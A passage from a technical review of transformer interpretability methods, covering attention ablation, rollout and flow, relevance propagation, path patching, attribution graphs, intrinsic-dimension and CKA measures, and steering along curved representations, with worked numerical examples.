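Kadem and Zheng describe how researchers responded to the dispute by switching attention heads off rather than just looking at them. Voita and colleagues, for example, removed 38 of the 48 heads they studied in a translation model, and quality fell by no more than 0.15 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. A tidy attention map is therefore no evidence that the model needs the head that produced it.

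Heads can also be specialised enough that suppressing them changes one kind of output. In 2025 Basile and colleagues labelled heads by the vocabulary that best matched what they write to the residual stream, rather than by their attention maps. Switching off the heads labelled "country" worsened answers about geography but not about other subjects, and suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language cut toxic output by 34 to 51 per cent.

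The review is less reliable on the earlier dispute. It attributes findings about correlations across BERT's heads to Serrano and Smith, but they tested no transformers, so its figures for other studies are worth checking against the original papers.

Besides creating unfamiliar states, ablating a head can mislead because other heads may compensate for its absence, or because the head may have several unrelated functions. Ablation also tests the whole head, while people use an attention map to make claims about individual tokens. If the token with the largest weight has a very short value vector, switching off the head can change the answer and seem to confirm the map, even though the effect comes from another token. Testing a bright cell requires removing only that weight and rescaling the others, as Serrano and Smith did.

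The consensus in the 2026 literature is a cautious middle position. Kadem and Zheng treat attention as a partial signal that needs causal testing. Mondal and Jagtap consider raw maps unreliable as causal explanations but note that people still widely use them for debugging.

Others try to improve on raw attention weights by combining them with gradients, as Serrano and Smith did in one of their rankings. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all heads and layers. They then divide the total among the tokens using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each token with its average contribution to every possible group of tokens. In one of their three versions, a group's value is the sum of its tokens'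 scores. Each token then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value equals its original score.

Bastings and Filippova raised a more basic objection in 2020, which *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts. They asked why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure the importance of the input. Deleting words and rerunning the model is a more direct way to test which words affected an answer. Attention weights are better suited to finding out where a particular head gets its information.

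## Tracing influence through several layers

Each position in a deep layer already holds information from many words, so a single attention map can't link a prediction to particular words or components. Making that link requires tracing influence through all the layers in between. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much of the network's computation they include.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

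Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that use only attention weights. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. It first averages the heads of a layer into one matrix W. Because the residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, it then averages W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies the results across layers:

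A(l) = 0.5W(l) + 0.5I
rollout = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1)

The entry in row i, column j of the result is the share of token i's final vector that the method traces back to input token j. The table shows a two-layer model reading "cats sleep". Each token in this model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

| Layer | Token being updated | Weights on "cats" and "sleep" | Averaged with the identity |
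|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cats | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | sleep | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | cats | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | sleep | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Information from "cats" can reach the final vector of "sleep" by two routes. It can move to "sleep" in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2 (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), or stay at "cats" in layer 1 and move in layer 2 (1 × 0.2 = 0.2). Rollout adds the two routes, giving "cats" 0.52 and "sleep" 0.48, although the map of layer 2 has a weight of only 0.4 on "cats".

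Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the most that could flow from each input token. A route carries only as much as its narrowest part allows, so "cats" gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. "Sleep" also gets 0.6, because the method computes each token's maximum separately and the results don't have to add up to 1. Flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

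Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the verb after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" will be singular or plural. They compared each token's score with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when they replaced the token with a blank. They also tested a small relative of BERT trained to judge sentiment. The table gives the rank correlations.

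| Task and measure of importance | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Rollout, all layers | Flow, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blanked tokens | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradient | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradient | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, rollout and flow are much better than the last layer's attention, but rollout is hardly better than the first layer's attention. None of the methods works well on the sentiment task.

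Rollout ignores most of what the network does with the weights. A weight of 0.8 counts as 0.8 even if the value vector is almost zero. At each layer, rollout attributes half of a token's new vector to the attention block, whatever the size of that block's update, and it leaves out the feed-forward blocks. The weights also have no sign, so if one route adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, rollout adds the two routes together even though their effects cancel. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) rightly uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices describe, not for the exact changes in the model's activations.

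Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, which raw attention weights cannot be. This gives attention flow some theoretical support, but less than it may seem, because these values fairly divide the flow through the attention graph rather than the model's output.

In models that generate text, rollout is also biased towards the earliest tokens. Suppose "sleep" divides its attention equally between "cats" and itself in every layer. The averaged matrix then gives "sleep" a weight of 0.75 on its own vector in each layer, so after 12 layers rollout traces only 0.75¹², or 3 per cent, to "sleep" and 97 per cent to "cats". Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

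### Passing the output score backwards

Relevance propagation includes more of the network. It passes the model's score for one answer back layer by layer, dividing it so that the shares at each layer add up to the original score. At a linear step, each input receives what it contributed. If an output of 6 is the sum of 8 and −2, the two inputs receive 8 and −2, so evidence against an answer counts as negative. Nonlinear steps need special rules. Early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

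*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines relevance with rollout. The method replaces each attention weight with its relevance multiplied by the gradient of the chosen answer's score, sets negative products to zero, then averages over heads and multiplies across layers as before. Unlike rollout, which gives the same map for every answer, this method can produce one map for the dog in a photograph and another for the cat.

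The researchers tested the maps on a vision transformer by gradually erasing pixels and measuring the model's accuracy. In the table, a lower accuracy score is better when they erase the highest-ranked pixels first, and a higher score is better when they erase the lowest-ranked first. They also measured how well each map overlapped with the outline of the object.

| Map | Accuracy score, highest-ranked erased first | Accuracy score, lowest-ranked erased first | Overlap with object |
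|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4% |
| Relevance and gradient, last layer | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9% |
| Relevance and gradient, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0% |

(The accuracy scores are areas under the accuracy curve, in per cent.)

Most of the gain over raw attention comes from changing what the map measures in the last layer, and multiplying across layers adds little.

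Chefer and colleagues' map still omits evidence against an answer. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) includes it and also passes relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so whatever made a head attend where it did gets some of the credit. The method takes about as much computation as one backward pass, the step that computes gradients, and can score individual neurons as well as words.

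More complete coverage doesn't guarantee a better answer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared token scores for BERT with the effect of masking each token in turn.

| Method | Correlation with masking, short film reviews | Correlation with masking, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| An older method that treats attention weights as constants | 0.52 | 0.26 |

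The older method, CP-LRP, agreed best with masking because it avoided the softmax rule, which relies on small changes predicting large ones. But AttnLRP did slightly better on short reviews in a different test, which removes many tokens in order of importance, so the ranking depends on the test.

AttnLRP can also give different explanations of the same function, as You and colleagues show. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. AttnLRP's rule for multiplication splits relevance equally between two factors. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Either way, setting any one of them to zero changes the output by 24. The scores are best treated as estimates that need checking by intervention.

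### Changing one route at a time

Activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, whereas path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set out in general form in 2023, changes only one component's contribution to another's input. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so one can replace a single term in that input.

1. Run the main prompt and a contrast prompt, and save every component's output.
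2. Take the receiver's input from the main run, subtract the sender's output, and add the sender's output from the contrast run.
3. Recompute the receiver with this input, while every other component before it keeps its saved output.
4. Pass the receiver's new output on to the later layers and measure the change in the answer.

For example, suppose head A writes 3 to the stream and the other components write 2, so heads B and C both read 5. In the contrast run, A writes 1. Patching the route from A to B makes B read 3 while C still reads 5. Ordinary activation patching would change both inputs to 3.

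GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can affect the later head's query, key or value, which makes 28,512 routes to test, even without the feed-forward blocks. Barez and colleagues describe a program called ACDC that automates the search. It works backwards from the output, replacing each connection and discarding it if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form a circuit. The threshold and the order of testing can both affect which connections remain.

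ACDC needs a run of the model for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient with respect to the connection × (main value − contrast value)

This estimate fails when the response isn't close to a straight line. For example, if a later component caps its input at 1, lowering a connection's value from 3 to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

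Like activation patching, all these methods trace only what differs between the two prompts.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to find how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and used contrast prompts that had other names and repeated none of them.

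The researchers started with each head's direct route to the output and worked backwards. Some late heads raised the score for "Mary" directly, and their attention maps show the last word giving a large weight to "Mary". The maps don't show why these heads attended to "Mary", so the researchers patched the routes into the heads' queries and identified four earlier heads. Changing those routes made the late heads give less weight to "Mary" and more to "John", so the earlier heads suppress the repeated name. Further patching showed where the earlier heads get the information that "John" is repeated.

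| Heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record the first "John" at the word after it |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | 7 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
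| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score for "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers attend to the same name as the name movers but have the opposite effect. An attention map can't distinguish the two kinds, because the difference lies in the value and output matrices.

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the margin between the two names fell by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads began to do the same work. Someone who tested the name movers only by ablation might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Path patching avoids this mistake for the direct route because it holds the other heads at their original outputs, so the backups can't respond.

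When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the original margin. This is strong evidence that the circuit produces most of the margin, but only for sentences built from their templates. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

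Such percentages can also mislead. A common score divides the change a patch produces by the gap between the two prompts, so a small gap can inflate it. If the margin is 1.0 on one prompt and 1.1 on the other, a patch that raises it from 1.0 to 1.5 scores 500 per cent. Barez and colleagues mention a bounded alternative from 2026.

### Attribution graphs

The nodes in the circuit for indirect objects are whole attention heads, and someone still has to work out what each one does. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are features that usually have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas".

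1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks. It reads the residual stream at each layer, activates a small number of features, and lets each feature write to that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt and substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks. Keep the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the block's.
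3. Compute the direct effect of each active feature on every later one and on the output.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the answer, and group similar features.
5. Test the result by switching features on or off in the original model.

Fixing the attention weights in step 2 makes the effects in step 3 linear. Suppose a feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 3 and writes the vector (1, 0). If a head copies this to the last word with a fixed attention weight of 0.5, it arrives as 3 × 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0). A later feature that reads the stream along (2, 1) then receives 1.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 3, which is the strength of the connection. If a feature writes to several layers or its output travels through several heads, the effects are summed.

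In one well-known case, Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention makes this convincing, because a graph describes the substitute network and the original might work differently.

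An attribution graph also doesn't require a contrast prompt, so it can include features that two matched prompts would share. The resulting graph is large, but Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.

The known failures are substantial:

- Without the error terms, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original model only about half the time. The error terms make the numbers match, but nobody can interpret them, and in some graphs they account for much of the answer.
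- A feature that stayed inactive has no node, even if the explanation is that something suppressed it.
- Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published graphs are therefore examples of success, not a typical sample.

### Why a head attended where it did

Another drawback of fixing the attention weights is that a graph can show a head carrying "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Selecting the right name is most of the task in indirect object identification. Selection is also most of the task in induction, where the head's copying is simple and the matching happens in the queries and keys.

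Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, addressed this in 2025 by applying features to the attention scores. The query and key behind each score both come from residual streams, which one can write as sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (activation of feature i at the query token) × (activation of feature j at the key token) × (interaction of i and j in this head)

The sum also has terms for the parts that the features don't capture. Suppose a feature for "a name comes next" has an activation of 2 at the last word, a feature for "this is a name" has an activation of 3 at "Mary", and their interaction is 0.4. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score for "Mary". If a feature for "John is repeated" interacts with the features of "John" and lowers the score for "John" by 4, this accounts for the choice of "Mary". Kamath and colleagues also split each connection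 in the graph among the heads that carry it, so a reader knows which head's scores to examine.

The method explains attention scores rather than weights. The softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the tokens, so a weight can be large because the token's own score is high or because the others are low. The method can also produce too many terms to examine easily. If two tokens have 100 active features each, one head has 10,000 pairs of features for a single cell of its attention map.

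Another approach simplifies the attention itself. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The fine-tuned model performed similarly to the original, and its attribution graphs had fewer components linking one feature to another. However, these graphs describe the fine-tuned model, which may not solve a task the same way as the original.

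### Cost and evidence

Attention weights remain attractive because they take little compute to obtain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes AT2, a method that learns to combine the weights of different heads into a score for each part of the input. AT2 ran more than twice as fast as a single forward pass, while a method based on ablation needed at least 32 passes for similar performance. The table compares an attention map with the methods that follow routes through the network.

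| Method | Cost for one text | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | One forward pass | Which positions one head drew on |
| Rollout | One forward pass and some matrix products | How attention could have carried information between tokens |
| Relevance propagation | About one forward and one backward pass | An estimate of how much each token added to an answer's score |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | An estimate of which connections matter to the difference between two prompts |
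| Path patching | Two forward passes, plus one for each route | That a route affects the difference between two prompts |
| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder, many backward passes and a person's time | A hypothesis about which features led to the answer, which interventions can test |

Researchers can use the faster methods to decide where to use the slower ones. In GPT-2 small, they could rank all 28,512 routes between heads with edge attribution patching, then test the top 50 with path patching, which would take 50 more forward passes. Testing another 50 chosen at random from the rest would help show whether the ranking had missed any important routes.

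## Measuring the shape of representations in the full space

PCA plots and t-SNE maps distort activations because they have only two dimensions. Researchers can avoid this by computing measures from the activations in the full space. The most common are the intrinsic dimension of one set of activations and a similarity score between two sets. Researchers can also start with a particular shape, such as a circle, and intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses it.

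### Dimension from two neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. The surface of a globe has an intrinsic dimension of two, because latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it. PCA would find variance in three directions, because the surface curves through three-dimensional space. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) notes that PCA gives the right dimension only if the points lie on a flat surface.

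Facco, Laio and colleagues introduced TwoNN, the usual estimator of intrinsic dimension for curved surfaces, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). TwoNN uses only the distances from each activation to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂.

1. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for each of the N activations.
2. If the activations near a point lie evenly across d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows as rᵈ. The chance that the second neighbour is at least μ times as far away as the first is then μ⁻ᵈ.
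3. It follows that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so the estimate is

d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

For four activations with ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5, the logarithms add up to 1.74, so the estimate is 4/1.74, or about 2.3. Some versions instead fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, as *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes.

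The table shows the median ratio for several dimensions.

| Dimension | Median ratio of second to first distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.007 |

In 100 dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically less than 1 per cent further away than its nearest, so the TwoNN estimate depends on tiny differences. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) reports that TwoNN is accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and underestimates higher dimensions.

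### Image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The estimated intrinsic dimension generally rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network. By the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units, it had fallen to between about 12 and 25. TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the peak values are lower bounds.

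Networks whose representations had a lower dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images. The correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94 across 14 networks, but these came from three families that also differ in depth and design, so the result doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network more accurate.

The comparisons with other data and networks are more informative.

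| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | The dimension stayed low and roughly constant across layers |
| Small network trained on randomly labelled digits | The dimension rose in the later layers |
| Random data with the same variances and correlations as VGG-16's last hidden layer | The dimension was far higher and kept growing with the sample |
| Number of principal components that hold 90 per cent of the variance in that layer | About 200, compared with a TwoNN estimate of about 18 |

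The third and fourth comparisons suggest that the activations lie on a curved surface. PCA also gave similar profiles for trained and untrained networks, so it missed a difference that TwoNN detected.

The rise in the early layers is puzzling because a layer computes its output from its input and can't add new ways for the images to vary. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) points out that the rise conflicts with a theoretical result that the rank of the activations (the number of directions they span) never increases from layer to layer.

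Ansuini and colleagues found a possible answer by adding a random amount of brightness to each image of a digit. This gave the images one more way to vary, but their estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. The variation in brightness stretched the data so far along one line that the other variation hardly affected the estimate. A network trained on these images still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and the dimension now rose in its early layers. So the early layers can raise the estimate by shrinking a dominant but irrelevant feature, which makes the other variation already in the data easier to detect.

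### Scale and sample size

The estimated dimension depends on how far apart neighbouring activations are. For points scattered throughout a long rope, the estimate is about three if neighbours are much closer together than the rope's thickness. If we keep only a few points, so that neighbours are further apart than the rope is thick, the estimate falls to about one. If the rope is coiled, the estimate can rise again at larger distances.

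Random noise raises the estimate at short distances, just as the rope's thickness does. Collecting more activations can make this worse, because it brings neighbours closer together. Ansuini and colleagues therefore repeated their estimates on random subsets of the data. In the later layers of one network, the estimates were stable across a wide range of sample sizes.

The dependence on scale is sometimes small. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports no significant difference when a related estimator used between 5 and 1,000 neighbours. A single value is much more trustworthy when it comes with a check across neighbourhood sizes.

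### Language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in five language models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. They took the activations at the last token of 20-token passages. Their estimator compares the distances from each point to its k-th and 2k-th neighbours. They chose k, usually around 32, from a range in which the estimate stayed flat. Halving or doubling k hardly changed the results.

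The dimension was in the tens, with a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and mostly ended by layer 20. In one model, OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. Some rise is expected, because the last token's activation depends on that token alone until attention brings in information from earlier words. But attention also does this for shuffled text, where the dimension stayed low. The peak also grew during training, so it reflects something the models learned about ordinary text.

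At the peak, probes became worse at detecting how long a sentence was or whether it contained a particular word. Probes for swapped words or an out-of-place noun reached roughly their best accuracy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models move from surface features to grammar and meaning at this stage. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) had associated meaning with the dip after the peak. Cheng and colleagues think the difference may be partly because the earlier study averaged over all tokens, so the choice of vector may affect the conclusion.

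Models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. The 15 data points came from five models, so they aren't independent. A higher peak also tended to go with better prediction, but this correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. Image classifiers did better with a lower dimension in their last hidden layer, so neither a high nor a low dimension is a general sign of quality. Cheng and colleagues say that showing causation will require interventions, such as removing layers or limiting their dimension.

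### Comparing two sets of activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two networks, or two layers, are in the way they arrange the same inputs. X has one row per input and one column for each number in the first layer's activation, and Y does the same for the second. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail* notes that X and Y can have different widths. Equivalently, one can write down the inner product of every pair of inputs in each network, treat the two tables as long vectors, and take the cosine of the angle between them. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it, as *POUR* (2025) shows.

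*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA because earlier measures ignored every invertible linear change. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, such a change can turn almost any set of activations into any other, so those measures can't distinguish between networks. CKA reliably matched layers in networks trained from different starting points, which is good evidence that it measures something the networks share.

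But CKA gives even more weight to features with large variance than PCA does, because its formula squares the variances. Suppose two networks both represent an irrelevant feature with variance 100, and each network's output depends only on a separate feature of its own with variance 1. If all the features are uncorrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although the networks' outputs are unrelated.

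CKA can also be low for networks that are almost the same. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) derives how the score changes when some points move and the rest stay in place. If we copy the earlier set of 1,000 activations, with 100 coordinates of variance 1 each, and add 1,000 to one coordinate of one activation, the CKA between the original and the copy is about 0.02, although the other 999 activations are identical. If two unrelated sets each contain such an outlier for the same input, their CKA is above 0.99. This matters in practice because language models often produce massive activations at the first token.

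Davari and colleagues also substantially changed the CKA scores of trained networks with little effect on the networks' behaviour. A CKA score therefore can't replace comparing how the networks behave.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can agree on the order of all the distances between activations, and so on every activation's nearest neighbours, yet fail a test based on CKA. The impostor data sets for t-SNE are an example of how this can happen. If 100 points form two equal clusters, with squared distances of 1 within clusters and 3 between them, adding 100 to every squared distance preserves the order but gives a CKA of only 0.29 with the original. The low CKA reflects a real loss of separation between the clusters, which t-SNE doesn't show.

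Cheng and colleagues mainly measured how highly each activation's nearest neighbour in one layer ranks among its neighbours in another. Linear CKA gave broadly similar results, and agreement between measures with different weaknesses is more convincing than either score alone. The number of inputs also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable with 10,000 images, while a version more sensitive to nearby points still varied slightly more with 30,000.

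### Days on a circle and characters on a curve

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) plotted groups of related sparse-autoencoder features and found circles for the days of the week and the months. Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can produce such a circle, so the plots could not show whether a model calculates with it.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a probe that reads the day's position on the circle, then changed the activation so that this position matched another day. The answers changed to fit the new day, and in some layers the effect was nearly as large as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other positions in the plane of the circle, the answer depended mostly on the angle. This is strong evidence that the models use the circle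 for these problems, though it doesn't show how they do the addition. Researchers can study that step more closely in a small network trained on modular addition, where circles also appear.

Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They averaged the activations for each character count and found that the averages formed a winding curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. PCA produces waves from almost any smoothly ordered data, so the winding alone was weak evidence of a mechanism.

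They then removed these six dimensions from the activations, which harmed line-break prediction much more than the prediction of other tokens. When they replaced the part of an activation within those dimensions with the average for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed to match the new count.

They also traced how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to a similar curve for the line's total width, so the two match best when only a few characters remain. Most findings about shape don't show how the model uses it.

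### Predicting the shape in advance

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated a shape before looking for it in the representations. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer of the sequence would assign to the possible hidden states.

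Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it produces the letter of its current state with probability 0.7 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.15. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1.

| Observed so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
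| a | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| a, after the next move | 0.590 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| a, b | 0.337 | 0.546 | 0.117 |

Each sequence gives a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one of the processes Shai and colleagues used, the points form an intricate fractal. Once the network was trained, a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle reproduced this fractal.

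The map may have recovered only the model's output, because in the example the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state exactly, so any model that predicts well must contain it. To test this, Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. Activations combined from several layers still distinguished these states, which shows that the information is present and has the predicted arrangement. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they did not test whether the model uses that arrangement.

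### Steering along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did intervene. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. In PCA plots, activations for means between 300 and 700 formed one curve, and activations for different standard deviations formed another.

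Probes confirmed that the activations contained the mean, distinguishing nine values of it with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve, as expected if the direction that represents an increase changes along the curve.

Steering with one fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line. If the months lie on a circle, a straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month, while a path along the circle passes through April. Sarfati and colleagues tested the same idea by moving activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. The standard deviation should have stayed at 100, but on the straight path it was much larger when the mean reached 500. On a path fitted to the curve of activations, it stayed closer to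 100.

The comparison somewhat favours the curved path, because Sarfati and colleagues fitted it to activations for intermediate means, while the straight path used only the two ends. A straight step from the average activation for 300 to the average for 500 would end at almost the same place as the curve. The result therefore shows that the midpoint of a steering vector need not represent the midpoint between two concepts, but it doesn't show that straight steps fail in general. The model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, its predictions became wider before settling.

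Sarfati works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that argues for studying these shapes. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a clearer example of leaving the curve, from a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The activations for different car positions formed a string. Moving the activations along a curve fitted to that string moved the car smoothly over the hills. Moving them along straight paths garbled the image, and some of those paths crossed another part of the string, which made the car jump.

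The post also shows how a list of separate features can hide a curve. Goodfire lists 23 sparse-autoencoder features on a curve of words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore". Their automatic labels describe things like words that begin with "Hor" or legal terms for the parties to a case, and none identifies rhyme as the common theme. An attribution graph built from such features could miss that theme too.

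So far, this evidence comes mainly from quantities with a known order, such as numbers, dates and positions. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that similar coordinates are harder to find for ordinary language. Even with numbers, they could not predict the activations for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the two separate curves. A second method, which steered along a path derived from the probes, preserved the standard deviation only when the mean was between about 300 and 500.

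### Tokens that do not lie on a manifold

Some sets of vectors may not form a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors in the lookup tables of several open language models. On a manifold of dimension d, the number of vectors within a distance r of a token grows roughly as rᵈ, so plotting that number against r on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line with slope d. Noise can make the line steeper at short distances, as with the rope, but a line that becomes steeper at longer distances is evidence against a manifold even with noise. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for many tokens.

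TwoNN returns a number for any set of points, but for such a vocabulary that number would average over neighbourhoods with different structures. The finding is about the vectors that enter the network, so it doesn't contradict the curves found in later layers, where each activation also depends on the surrounding text.

### Patching through a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions on part of an activation can also mislead, because patching along a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

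Suppose a network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is the first number plus twice the second. The second number is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. The third follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1.

| What we patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
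|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |

Patching the last direction completely reverses the output, although patching either of its parts alone has no effect. The patch uses the difference in the third number to activate the second number.

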